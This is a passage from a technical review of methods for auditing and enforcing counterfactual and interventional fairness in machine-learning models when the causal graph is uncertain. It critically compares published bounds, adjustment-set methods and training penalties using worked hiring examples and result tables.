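Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness differ, and this difference also limits what independence tests can show. The tests cannot detect an influence that cancels out across people, as in the coin-flip example by Salimi and colleagues. They give an auditor evidence of demographic parity, but the auditor must assume faithfulness to infer counterfactual fairness from it.

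Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for demographic parity were fairer and more accurate than the three methods of Kusner and colleagues. But this result provides little evidence about models built on non-descendants. Rosenblatt and Witter considered features that do not depend on the protected attributes too rare to be useful, so their version of that method used every feature except the protected attributes. Silva points out that this is the opposite of the original idea.

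### Selecting features by independence tests

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, use independence tests to select features without learning a graph at all. They aim for interventional fairness, so the user also supplies a list of admissible attributes. The method has two phases:

1. Keep a feature if it is independent of the sensitive attribute when some subset of the admissible attributes, possibly none, is held fixed.
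2. From the remaining features, keep those that are independent of the outcome when the admissible attributes and the features from phase 1 are held fixed.

Features from phase 1 add no information about the sensitive attribute beyond what the admissible attributes contain. Features from phase 2 add some, but they do not help predict the outcome, so an ideal predictor would ignore them.

Without admissible attributes, phase 1 tests whether each feature is statistically dependent on the sensitive attribute, as in the previous sections. Given faithfulness, this excludes every descendant of the attribute, even if the attribute has causes, because descendants always depend on it. But it also rejects harmless features that depend on the attribute without being its descendants. For example, if the company knew that age affects back injuries and not the other way round, the strict method of Zuo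 and colleagues could keep age, while phase 1 would drop it because older applicants have more injuries.

Running many tests produces more false results, so Galhotra and colleagues also test features in groups. If a group passes, they keep all its features. Otherwise, they split it in half and test each half. When only a few features are biased, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

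Phase 2 is riskier because, as Galhotra and colleagues note, it protects fairness only if the trained model is optimal. In their experiments, several features from phase 2 influenced the predictions, which would not happen with an optimal model. A model fitted to limited data can therefore pass on sensitive information through these features.

They used data on medical spending, credit, reoffending and income to compare their method with one that first learned a graph with PC. Selecting features by tests alone gave fairer and more accurate models. But they measured fairness by statistical association, so the results do not show whether the selected features were free of causal influence.

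A later method, *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023), starts from the features most relevant to the outcome and accepts those that are independent of the sensitive attribute given its Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting that attribute. This condition is too weak to ensure counterfactual fairness. If sex affected strength only through education, strength would pass because it would be independent of sex given education, even though it descends from sex.

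### Bounds when the graph is known

Instead of dropping descendants of the sensitive attribute, a designer can keep them and calculate how unfair the model could be. This is hard even when the causal graph is known. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) consider people who share the same values of certain features. They prove that the counterfactual for these people is unidentifiable exactly when at least one of those features both descends from the sensitive attribute and influences the decision.

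Suppose the company considers only sex and whether an applicant has a trade certificate, and that sex influences who gets one. It hires 60% of women with a certificate, 80% of men with one and 30% of men without. To work out the chance that a woman with a certificate would have been hired as a man, we need to know whether she would still have got the certificate. We cannot determine this from the graph, because it contains no equations. Wu and colleagues therefore allow both possibilities. Her chance as a man is between 30% and 80%, so being a man would change it by between −0.3 and +0.2.

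These bounds can be wider than necessary. Suppose that 70% of men and 50% of women have certificates, that nothing causes sex, and that certificates share no hidden cause with any other variable. Each person would have a certificate as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or never. The two percentages imply that between 20% and 50% of people would have one as either sex, so at least 40% of the women with certificates would also have had one as men. If the women with certificates had been men, their average chance would therefore be between 50% and 80%, which puts the effect between −0.1 and +0.2. *PC-Fairness* (2019) generalises this reasoning, including to path-specific effects. It describes each way a variable can respond to its causes and finds the bounds by optimisation.

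If the company also assumes that being a man never prevents anyone from getting a certificate, the effect is exactly +0.2. But assumptions like this about the equations can be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues tested Kusner and colleagues' additive-noise method on simulated data where the noise was not additive. With logistic regression, the model had an unfairness of 1.0 for one of four profiles, so changing the sensitive attribute would have changed the decision for everyone with that profile. A model that used only non-descendants had zero unfairness for all four.

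### Bounds when the graph is a CPDAG

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, extend these bounds to a CPDAG. Their method, CF-ICG, first looks only at the edges around the sensitive attribute. It finds the attribute's known causes, its known effects and the neighbours whose edges are undirected. It sorts these undecided neighbours into maximal cliques, which are the largest groups in which every pair is adjacent. The members of a clique could all be causes of the attribute at once. CF-ICG then classifies each of the other features with independence tests:

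- If the feature is independent of the attribute given its known causes, it is a definite non-descendant.
- If it still depends on the attribute given the known causes and all undecided neighbours, or given the known causes and any one of the cliques, whichever clique is chosen, it is a definite descendant.
- Otherwise, it is a possible descendant.

In the back injury example, the injury has no known causes, and heavy work and exercise each form a clique of one. Grip strength depends on the injury both when only heavy work is held fixed and when only exercise is held fixed. It is therefore a definite descendant of the injury, which matches the result from the critical set. If holding some clique fixed had removed the dependence, common causes could have explained all of it.

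Su and colleagues calculate the bounds for a profile by considering every combination of its possible descendants that might respond to the sensitive attribute, which gives 2ᵏ combinations for k possible descendants. The worst case requires only the combination in which all of them respond. This combination gives the widest interval because a feature that may take any value can also keep its current one. There is always a candidate graph in which all possible descendants are descendants, because all of the attribute's undirected edges can point away from it. The worst case over the whole CPDAG is therefore no worse than the bounds for that graph.

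Su and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated data with 20 variables, using a profile of two features with four combinations of values. Wu and colleagues had done a similar test with a known graph of five variables and 100,000 records. The profiles in the two tests are unrelated:

| Profile | Known graph: interval | Known graph: true effect | CPDAG: interval | CPDAG: true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
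| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

All eight intervals contain the true effect, but three of the four for the CPDAG also contain zero. For profile 3, changing the sensitive attribute would change the chance of a positive decision by 21 percentage points, yet the interval is compatible with no unfairness. The intervals are about as wide with a known graph as with a CPDAG, which suggests that much of the width comes from not knowing the equations, although the two tests used different data.

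### Enforcing a worst-case limit

CF-ICG then adjusts the model so that both ends of each unfairness interval stay within a limit C, which Su and colleagues set to 0.05. They train an ordinary model and change some of its decisions at random, using optimisation to choose the probabilities of these changes that lose the least accuracy.

This allows little use of a descendant that is part of the profile. In the certificate example, the hiring rates for men with and without one would both have to be within 5 points of the rate for women with a certificate. A certificate could then raise a man's chance of being hired by at most 10 points, instead of 50.

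In the simulations, however, the profile contained only two of the 10 to 40 variables. The limit therefore applied to the average over everyone who shared those two values, and the model could still treat individuals within that group unfairly. This probably explains part of why CF-ICG was more accurate than the strict method, which protects each individual if its graph is right.

Su and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 records per graph, with PC learning the CPDAG:

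| Variables | Unfairness, strict | Unfairness, CF-ICG | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, CF-ICG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| 40 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 74.8% | 78.7% |

The strict method's unfairness ranged from 0.052 to 0.073. It should have been zero, as it was for a model that used the true non-descendants, which suggests that the learned graphs misclassified some descendants as non-descendants. CF-ICG was more accurate than the strict method in every setting, but its unfairness exceeded its own limit of 0.05 in three of the four. Neither method kept its guarantee when the graph was learned from data, though both were fairer than a model without any fairness constraint, whose unfairness ranged from 0.102 to 0.211.

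Su and colleagues also randomly removed or reversed edges in graphs with 20 variables and 40 edges, with error rates from 20% to 60%. The strict method and CF-ICG both became less accurate and less fair as the error rate rose, but CF-ICG deteriorated much less. Su and colleagues attribute CF-ICG's smaller decline to its use of only the edges around the sensitive attribute.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a variable in these graphs has four edges on average. With an error rate of 20%, all four are correct only about 41% of the time, and with an error rate of 60%, less than 3% of the time. Another likely reason is that the limit restricts how differently the model can treat people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, and this part of the constraint works even if the graph is wrong.

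On three real datasets, CF-ICG's unfairness was between 0.037 and 0.048, against 0.077 to 0.188 for the strict method. This comparison is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues took the "true" graph from the learned CPDAG, where a definite non-descendant cannot be a descendant. If the strict method had used the same CPDAG, its unfairness should have been zero.

### What the intervals cover

CF-ICG's intervals account for uncertainty about the equations, because they allow the descendants in a profile to take any value in the counterfactual world. They also cover every graph in the CPDAG. But they assume that the CPDAG is correct and that the probabilities estimated from the sample are exact. Errors in these assumptions pushed CF-ICG over its limit, so an auditor who reports the intervals as a guarantee is overstating what they cover.

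Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, compute an interval for unfairness that includes part of the sampling error. They learn a class of graphs with FCI and discard those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they repeatedly draw random equations and noise distributions that fit the data and calculate the unfairness each time. Their interval is the middle 95% of all the results. The method assumes nothing about the form of the equations, but it requires categorical data with finitely many categories, for which a limited number of noise states can represent any set of equations.

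They applied it to the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants. For people under 30 with more than two prior offences and a felony charge, being over 30 would raise the chance of a high score by 1 to 25 percentage points, compared with 3 to 37 points for those with a misdemeanour charge. These ranges do not include uncertainty about the graph, because background knowledge had reduced the class to a single graph for each sensitive attribute.

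When the data cannot determine the effect, the share of draws near each value depends on the prior distribution that the analyst chose for the equations. The true effect can therefore lie outside the interval containing the middle 95% of draws, however many records there are. Rho and colleagues say that using the smallest and largest draws instead can approximate the worst case, which gives an even wider interval.

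## Interventional fairness when the variables to adjust for are uncertain

Interventional fairness compares the scores people would get under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). To calculate these from observational data, an auditor has to adjust for the right variables. If there are no admissible attributes, adjusting for the parents of the sensitive attribute is always enough, because every path that produces a non-causal association starts with an arrow into the attribute. The auditor therefore only needs to know which of the attribute's neighbours cause it, but a CPDAG may leave those edges undirected.

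### One effect for each possible set of parents

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, calculate the effect once for each set of parents that the CPDAG allows for the attribute, which gives a set of possible effects. Their method is called IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". They assume normally distributed variables, so each effect is the coefficient on the attribute in a linear regression that also includes that set of parents.

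For the construction company with only sex, education and strength on file, six graphs fit the data. If we ignore for a moment that nothing causes sex, IDA gives four possible effects of being a woman on the score:

| Supposed causes of sex | Number of graphs | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −22 |
| Education | 1 | −13 |
| Strength | 1 | +6 |
| Education and strength | 2 | −3 |

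Only the first row remains under the rule that nothing causes sex. No such rule applies to a back injury or a disability, so an auditor may have to accept the whole set.

IDA doesn't need to list the graphs. It takes each subset of the attribute's undirected neighbours, treats its members as causes and the other neighbours as effects, and checks that this creates no new v-structure at the attribute. In a CPDAG, this holds when every two of the supposed causes are adjacent. Maathuis and colleagues prove that each subset that passes occurs in at least one member of the class. In the back injury example, the possible sets of causes are heavy work alone, exercise alone, or neither.

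The local method does not count how many graphs give each effect. In an example from *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022), six of the ten graphs have the same set of parents, and the method's output would not include that number. An auditor who wants only the largest or smallest effect does not need these counts.

A fairness auditor needs the largest effect in the range. Maathuis and colleagues instead ranked genes by the smallest effect in each set, which is a lower bound on the true effect, because they wanted to find genes worth knocking out in a bacterium.

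Both ends of the range can be wrong if the CPDAG is wrong. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that the true graph is among the candidates in the limit of large samples, but a company with 500 records can't rely on that guarantee. The local check can also hide signs that the CPDAG is wrong. For example, PC sometimes returns four variables joined in a square of undirected edges, and any way of directing these edges creates a cycle or a new v-structure. A method that lists whole graphs would fail on this output, but the local method still returns a set of effects.

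### When the effect has a single value

Sometimes all the candidate graphs give the same effect. Perković (2019), in *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, proves that the effect of a set of intervened variables on an outcome is identifiable from an MPDAG if and only if no possibly causal path from the set to the outcome starts with an undirected edge. Paths that pass through a second variable in the set do not count.

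When the condition holds, Perković's formula treats variables joined by undirected edges as one block. In the company's three-variable graph, with both arrows out of sex known, education and strength form a block:

P(Ŷ | do(A = a)) = Σₑ,ₛ P(Ŷ | a, e, s) P(e, s | a)

The formula uses the joint distribution of education and strength for each sex, so it doesn't matter which of them causes the other.

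An undirected edge at the sensitive attribute doesn't always prevent identification when the outcome is an ordinary variable. In one of Perković's examples, the graph has an undirected edge between X and V, but the effect of X on the two remaining variables is identifiable because no possibly causal path to them goes through V. Adding a score Ŷ that uses every variable creates an arrow from V to Ŷ, so X — V → Ŷ becomes a possibly causal path that starts with an undirected edge. Changing X then changes what V adds to the score if X causes V, but not if V causes X, so the two graphs can give different effects.

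### Training with a fairness penalty

In 2024, Zuo and colleagues used this result to train models that may use every feature, including descendants of the sensitive attribute. They add the prediction to the MPDAG, with an arrow from each feature, and prove that the larger graph is still an MPDAG. Perković's condition then simplifies, and the effect on the score is identifiable if and only if no undirected edge joins an intervened variable to one outside the intervened set. If there are no admissible attributes, the condition is that A has no undirected edges.

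They call a predictor ε-approximately fair if its score distributions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) differ by at most ε, with the admissible attributes held fixed. In training they don't impose ε directly, but minimise

average prediction error + λ × difference between the two distributions

A larger λ buys more fairness at the cost of accuracy. To measure the difference, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many functions of the scores. With the usual choice of functions, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The training has three steps:

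1. Fit a distribution for each block of variables given its parents.
2. Draw artificial records from these distributions under each intervention.
3. Train a neural network to predict well on the real records and to give similar scores on the artificial ones.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on random linear graphs of 5 to 30 variables, with ten graphs of each size and 1,000 records per graph. The strict method, which uses only definite non-descendants, had almost no unfairness but much larger errors. For some values of λ, the penalised model was about as fair as the strict one and about as accurate as a model with no constraint. On a credit dataset of 32,581 borrowers, the strict method could not run because every feature was a descendant of age in the graph.

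These results are good evidence that dropping all descendants wastes information, but weaker evidence about how well the method works when the graph is uncertain. In the main simulations, Zuo and colleagues took the CPDAG from the true graph and added whatever background knowledge made the effect identifiable, so the graph never contained a wrong edge or an undirected edge at A.

The graph also makes no difference in a large class of cases. If the sensitive attribute has no causes and there are no admissible attributes, the penalty only enforces demographic parity. The graph matters when the sensitive attribute has causes, as a disability may, or when the user names admissible attributes.

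For attributes with undirected edges, Zuo and colleagues suggest trying every valid combination of edge directions at A and penalising the average unfairness. Each combination gets the same weight, even though one may represent six graphs and another only one.

### Averages, worst cases and their price

Suppose that injured applicants average one year less heavy work and two hours less exercise a week, and that the company gives 4 points for each year of heavy work and 3 for each weekly hour of exercise. Injured applicants then score 10 points lower on average. The CPDAG allows three graphs, and the company can try to offset the effect by giving injured applicants a bonus:

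| Graph | No bonus | Bonus of 6 | Bonus of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury affects heavy work and exercise | −10 | −4 | −3 |
| Heavy work affects injury, injury affects exercise | −6 | 0 | +1 |
| Exercise affects injury, injury affects heavy work | −4 | +2 | +3 |

A bonus of 6 minimises the average size of the effect across the three graphs, and a bonus of 7 minimises the largest. If the company minimises the average, it accepts an effect of 4 points under the first graph in exchange for smaller effects under the other two. It has no good reason to do so, since the data do not make any of the three graphs more likely than the others.

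But guarding against the worst case limits how much weight the company can give to heavy work and exercise. If the company knew that the first graph was true, it could keep both weights and cancel the effect with a bonus of 10. Because it doesn't know this, it cannot get the worst case below 3 points by changing the bonus alone. To get it down to 1 point, it would have to cut the weight on heavy work from 4 to 2 and the weight on exercise from 3 to 1, with a bonus of 3. To get it to zero, it would have to ignore both features, as it would under the strict method.

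### Training against the worst case

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, train a model in this way. They list the possible parent sets with IDA's local check. If background knowledge has turned the CPDAG into an MPDAG, they also reject any set that would create a cycle of three variables through A. For each remaining set, they fit a model of the probability that a person has A = 1 given those parents, and use it to reweight the records so that the supposed parents no longer differ between the groups. They then alternate between estimating the effects and updating the predictor, which minimises

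average squared error + λ × maxₘ (average amount by which |τᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾| exceeds C)

Here τᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the estimated effect for person i if the m-th parent set is right, and C is the effect the designer will tolerate.

To show why a model should keep the descendants of A, they give an example in which A raises two features, X₁ and X₂, by the same amount. In their graph, the difference X₁ − X₂ doesn't depend on A but still helps to predict the outcome. However, the CPDAG for these three variables is X₁ — A — X₂, which also allows X₁ to cause A. In that case, raising A raises only X₂, so the difference depends on A. Worst-case training would therefore penalise the predictor they recommend. This is right when the graph is unknown, but it prevents the model from reaching the accuracy in the example.

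The loss function also has a flaw that can reduce accuracy without making the model fairer. Li and colleagues divide each person's score by the estimated probability of that person's value of A, and multiply the result by −1 if A = 0. The average of these numbers over everyone is a valid estimate of the effect. But they then regress the numbers on all the features and penalise the fitted value for each person. Suppose that every applicant gets a score of 100, half are women, and nothing causes sex. Each woman contributes +200 and each man −200, which correctly averages to zero. But if 70% of the applicants with little education are women, the fitted value for those applicants is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 = 80, so the loss function would penalise a score that is the same for everyone. Regressing only on the supposed parents of A would avoid this.

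They tested the method on random linear graphs with 1,000 records each, and used PC to learn the CPDAG. Unfairness is the typical difference between a person's predictions under the two interventions. In the setting with less noise, the results for the smallest and largest graphs were:

| Method | Error (10 variables) | Unfairness (10 variables) | Error (40 variables) | Unfairness (40 variables) |
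|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.538 | 0.067 |
| Strict | 0.747 | 0.128 | 0.630 | 0.038 |
| Zuo and colleagues' penalty | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues' worst case | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.606 | 0.036 |

The worst-case method did best among the constrained methods, but its lead in fairness was much smaller than the variation between datasets. The standard deviation of its unfairness was 0.175 with 10 variables and 0.054 with 40. A safer conclusion is that it was about as fair as the strict method and more accurate.

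All three constrained methods remained quite unfair, partly because the right adjustment set was often missing from the list found from the learned graph. Taking the maximum over a list protects people only if the right set is on it. When Li and colleagues checked the sets found from the learned graphs against the true ones, precision was 0.438 and recall was 0.265. Forcing half of the true arrows into the graph raised these to 0.742 and 0.400.

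Two of the three tests on real data do not involve a worst case. Their sensitive attributes were race (COMPAS) and sex (Adult), and Li and colleagues assumed that these have no causes, so the only possible parent set was the empty one. On Adult, the constrained model had a lower error than the unconstrained one (0.375 against 0.433). This suggests that the unconstrained model was poorly trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making the model fair. The third test used data on Open University students, with disability as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness was 0.024 for the worst-case method, 0.027 for the penalty of Zuo and colleagues and 0.031 for a model that only left out disability, with standard deviations of about 0.02 or more.

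### Graphs over groups of variables

If wrong graphs are the main problem, it may help to learn a simpler graph. Chikahara does this by grouping the variables and learning only how the groups are connected. With 45 variables there are 990 pairs that might share an edge, but with 15 groups of three there are only 105. The method has five steps:

1. The user sorts the variables into groups. In Chikahara's hiring example, gender and nationality form the sensitive group, two physical tests form the admissible group, and medical results and education are the others. One group has an arrow to another if any of its members has an arrow to any member of the other.
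2. An algorithm called CLOC tests whole groups for independence and returns a CPDAG over groups.
3. The method lists the sets of groups that could be the parents of the sensitive group.
4. It adds further groups to a set when the parents alone might leave a non-causal path open.
5. It trains the predictor with a penalty on the largest unfairness across the sets.

The third step is harder than with single variables because colliders behave differently in graphs over groups. Suppose that education affects only strength, age affects only eyesight, and the company puts strength and eyesight in one group called tests. The graph over groups is then education → tests ← age. Holding both tests fixed does not make education and age dependent, as it would with a single-variable collider, because neither test is a common effect of the two. CLOC therefore records, for each chain of three groups, whether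 the outer two become dependent when the middle one is held fixed. Two groups that are not adjacent can both be parents of the sensitive group if holding it fixed does not make them dependent. A second condition excludes cycles.

In the fourth step, the method follows the possible non-causal paths outwards and adds groups that block them. If it cannot confirm that a set blocks every path, it splits the groups responsible into single variables and learns the graph again. In the extreme case, the result is an ordinary CPDAG over single variables.

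To compute the penalty, the method reweights the records for each adjustment set, much as Li and colleagues do, and compares the resulting score distributions using the MMD. Three yes-or-no sensitive attributes have eight combinations of values, which gives 28 pairs of distributions to compare. Chikahara shows that the sum of the squared distances between all pairs is proportional to the sum of the squared distances from each distribution to their average, so eight comparisons are enough.

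### How the three methods compared

Chikahara tested the methods on 20 simulated datasets for each size, with 5,000 records per dataset, random groups of three variables, and no admissible attributes. The table gives the results for linear data. The last column gives the results when each method received the true CPDAG, over variables or over groups, instead of learning it.

| Variables | Method | Error | Unfairness (± standard deviation) | Unfairness with the true CPDAG |
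|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Zuo and colleagues | 0.647 | 0.069 ± 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 15 | Li and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.069 ± 0.081 | 0.019 |
| 15 | Chikahara | 0.643 | 0.060 ± 0.054 | 0.021 |
| 30 | Zuo and colleagues | 0.663 | 0.071 ± 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 30 | Li and colleagues | 0.964 | 0.072 ± 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 30 | Chikahara | 0.660 | 0.056 ± 0.052 | 0.014 |
| 45 | Zuo and colleagues | 0.671 | 0.040 ± 0.011 | 0.018 |
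| 45 | Li and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.052 ± 0.052 | 0.010 |
| 45 | Chikahara | 0.669 | 0.020 ± 0.036 | 0.013 |

With 15 and 30 variables, the differences in fairness between the methods could be due to chance. With 45, Chikahara's method has an unfairness of 0.020, a little over two standard errors below each of the other two methods if we treat the results as independent. That is moderate evidence of a real advantage. The standard deviation of 0.036 around this mean implies that most of the models were very fair and a few were not.

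In the last column, where the methods were given the true CPDAG, all three were about equally fair, and Chikahara's was nominally the least fair at 15 variables. So the advantage of grouping comes from making fewer mistakes about the graph, not from a better penalty. This supports Chikahara's explanation more directly than the comparison of learned graphs does. But each method learned its graph with a different algorithm (GES for Zuo and colleagues, PC for Li and colleagues, CLOC for Chikahara), so part of the gap on learned graphs may be due to the algorithm.

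The assumption that no undirected edge touches A turned out to be dangerous. In denser graphs with 45 variables, the method of Zuo and colleagues had an unfairness of 0.302, about five times that of a model with no fairness constraint (0.061). The figure was 0.020 for Chikahara's method and 0.044 for that of Li and colleagues. Chikahara blames the undirected edges, and a wrong adjustment could well make a model less fair. This cannot be the full explanation, because the unfairness of Zuo and colleagues' method fell to 0.108 with the true CPDAG.

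On the linear data, Chikahara's method had errors 21% to 37% higher than the unconstrained model's. A model restricted to the true non-descendants of the sensitive attributes had errors 83% to 102% higher, but no unfairness.

A strict worst-case requirement may reduce accuracy even more than these results suggest. The maximum is hard to train on, so Chikahara uses a smooth approximation called Mellowmax. With the setting in the main experiments, it turns two discrepancies of 0 and 0.06 into 0.034, which is much closer to their average of 0.03 than to their maximum. If the penalties in training are about that small, the method is closer to averaging over the adjustment sets than to guarding against the worst one. Chikahara reports that the true maximum led to higher errors and suggests that the smooth version makes training more stable. The smooth version may also have lower errors because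 it imposes a weaker fairness requirement.

### What grouping assumes and what it loses

The groups must not form a cycle, but it is easy to create one by accident. For example, strong teenagers may get places on building courses that then make them stronger. If a company puts teenage strength and current strength in one group, arrows run both ways between that group and education. Chikahara tested partitions with cycles on linear data and found the method hardly fairer than a model that only left out the sensitive attributes. The method's unfairness was 0.072, 0.041 and 0.027 for 15, 30 and 45 variables, compared with 0.071, 0.034 and 0.035 for the simpler model.

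Even good groups lose detail about the individual variables in them. If a group contains strength and hand size, an arrow from sex to the group doesn't show whether sex affects strength, hand size, or both. A user also can't declare strength admissible without declaring the rest of its group admissible. Because the sensitive attributes form one group, the penalty covers changes to all of them together and doesn't show how much of the unfairness comes from each.

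A more practical limitation is that the method cannot yet use background knowledge about arrows, which Chikahara leaves to future work. A company therefore can't specify that nothing causes sex. If the learned graph has an undirected edge between sex and education, the method will also account for the possibility that education causes sex, which will make its predictions less accurate.

### Admissible attributes

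When we name an admissible attribute, we intervene on both it and the sensitive attribute, and adjusting for one set of variables may not be enough to find their joint effect. In the company's graph, education is an effect of sex and a cause of both strength and the score. We have to adjust for education to find the effect of strength, but doing so would remove the part of sex's effect that education transmits. Perković gives an example with this structure and shows that it has no adjustment set, although the joint effect is identifiable.

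Chikahara's formula uses a single set for both interventions. For the company's score with strength held fixed, it gives −3 if education is in the set and +6 if it is not. The true value is −8, and taking the worst case over several sets does not help when none of them is right. Still, the error may often be small, since in simulations with an admissible group the method had lower unfairness than Zuo and colleagues' method (0.024 against 0.039 with 45 variables, linear data).

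The formula that Zuo and colleagues take from Perković does give −8, because it uses the distribution of education for each sex. But it requires knowing that education affects strength. If the edge between education and strength is undirected, it connects an intervened variable to one that is not intervened on, and the effect is not identifiable.

One could instead follow Li and colleagues' suggestion to treat admissible attributes like sensitive ones and list the possible parents of both, but the parents chosen from each list must be consistent with each other. If the injury is sensitive and heavy work is admissible, each is a possible parent of the other, but no graph allows both at once. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) shows that combining the local lists generally produces such impossible pairs as well as valid ones, and gives an algorithm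 that keeps only the combinations that occur in some graph. An auditor who skips this step will still cover every valid combination, but the worst case may come from a combination that no graph allows, and the company would give up accuracy to guard against it.

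## Auditing a model across many candidate graphs

An auditor with several candidate graphs can fit a causal model to each one, calculate what each person's score would have been with a different sensitive attribute, and compare the results. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, used this idea to train predictors. Because experts may disagree about which arrows exist, which hidden variables matter and which paths count as unfair, the designer writes a causal model for each view and trains a single predictor to be nearly fair under all of them.

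They require predictions to be only nearly fair because exact counterfactual fairness under several models leaves little information to predict with. Each model pairs a person's file with the file the same person would have had with another sex, and a fair predictor must score both files equally. In the earlier nonlinear example, a woman with a strength of 53 would have had 64.5 as a man under one graph and 67 under the other, so a predictor that is fair under both must give all three files the same score. Adding models forces more files to share a score, until only a constant score is fair under all of them. Two models can be enough if they give a range of possible counterfactuals instead of a single one.

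Russell and colleagues therefore let a person's prediction change by more than a small amount ε, but only with probability δ or less. Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σₘ (average amount by which the change under model m exceeds ε)

They choose the smallest λ for which the condition holds for 95% of people under every model.

The experiments used two models of the law school data and two of the COMPAS data. As expected, allowing a person's prediction to change more made the predictors more accurate. But the two law school models have the same arrows from race and differ only in their hidden variables and equations, so this test is weak evidence of how well the method handles uncertain graphs. Some settings are also lenient, such as δ = 0.5, which lets a person's prediction change by more than ε half of the time.

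A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known models, whereas people who don't know the true model often have only data.

### Learning the list from data

Valério and colleagues learn the list instead of writing it by hand. Their method, CF-GU (counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty), audits a finished classifier in five steps:

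1. Draw many resamples of the training data, with replacement.
2. Learn a CPDAG from each resample.
3. List every member of each CPDAG that agrees with the background knowledge.
4. Fit linear equations to each of these graphs, using the resample it came from.
5. Change A for each person in a separate test set, calculate the counterfactual features under each graph, and count how many decisions switch.

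The main result is the switch rate, the share of rejected people whom the classifier would have accepted with the other value of A. CF-GU reports the average switch rate over all the graphs and the interval containing the middle 95% of the values.

In a simulation with a sensitive attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, they used 100 resamples of 800 records. For a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, the results were:

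| Background knowledge | Graphs | Average switch rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes first in the causal order | 109 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| A does not affect X₁ (false) | 209 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

Almost none of the 327 graphs has a switch rate near the average of 0.210. The totals imply that 91 resamples gave the chain A — X₁ — X₂, which has three members, and nine gave a complete graph, which has six. In 200 of the graphs, A influences neither feature, so no decision switches. In 109 graphs, A comes first, and the switch rate is around 0.6. In the other 18, A comes between the two features.

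So the average is low mainly because A comes first in only a third of the graphs. More data would not change this if the CPDAG remained a chain, since A would still come first in one of its three graphs. Pooling also gives a resample with a complete graph twice the weight of one with a chain, so resamples that settle fewer directions count for more.

Once the auditor specifies that A comes first, little doubt about the graph remains. Of the 109 graphs, 91 are the same chain. The other 18 differ from each other only in the direction between X₁ and X₂, which does not affect the counterfactuals when the equations are linear and nothing causes A. The interval from 0.503 to 0.712 therefore mostly reflects differences in the fitted coefficients. The interval also excludes the sampling error of the test set. Only about 100 of the 200 people in that set had A = 0, which alone gives a standard error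 of at least five percentage points.

The last row of the table shows that an interval can be narrow and wrong. A does affect X₁ in the simulated data, but the false assumption removes almost all the graphs in which changing A would make a difference. The interval describes how much the results vary under the auditor's assumptions, and it may not contain the true rate.

### When background knowledge appears to add uncertainty

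Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Without background knowledge, 100 resamples of 4,920 records gave 57 distinct CPDAGs and 1,061 DAGs. They then specified that race, age and sex come before the other variables and have no arrows between them, which left 29 CPDAGs and 352 DAGs.

They measure disagreement between the graphs using entropy. An arrow's entropy is 0 if it appears in all of the graphs or in none, and 1 if it appears in half of them. The average over all arrows fell from 0.588 to 0.262 when they added the background knowledge. But it rose from 0.259 to 0.329 in the part of the graph that contains race and its descendants. They conclude that the algorithm's results on what race influences became less certain.

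Some of this increase may be real. If race has no causes, any edge between race and another variable must point away from race, so uncertainty about whether the edge exists is also uncertainty about whether race directly affects that variable.

But the average can also rise when no arrow has become more uncertain, because it covers only arrows that appear in at least one graph. Suppose one arrow appears in half of the graphs and three others each appear in 1% of them. Their entropies are 1, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the average is 0.31. If background knowledge excludes the three rare arrows, the average rises to 1, although the remaining arrow is as uncertain as before. So Valério and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a rise in entropy means the data do not support the added knowledge.

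The entropy is also a poor guide to how certain the audit is. The background knowledge narrowed the intervals for the switch rates. For the gradient-boosted classifier, 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been African-American, and both ends of the interval were 28.8%.

The interval has no width, probably because predictions from decision trees change in steps and features such as prior convictions are whole numbers, so slightly different counterfactuals lead to the same decision. The rate is still uncertain. Even if all 1,230 defendants in the test set had counted towards it, its standard error would have been 1.3 percentage points.

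### Weighting graphs by how well they fit

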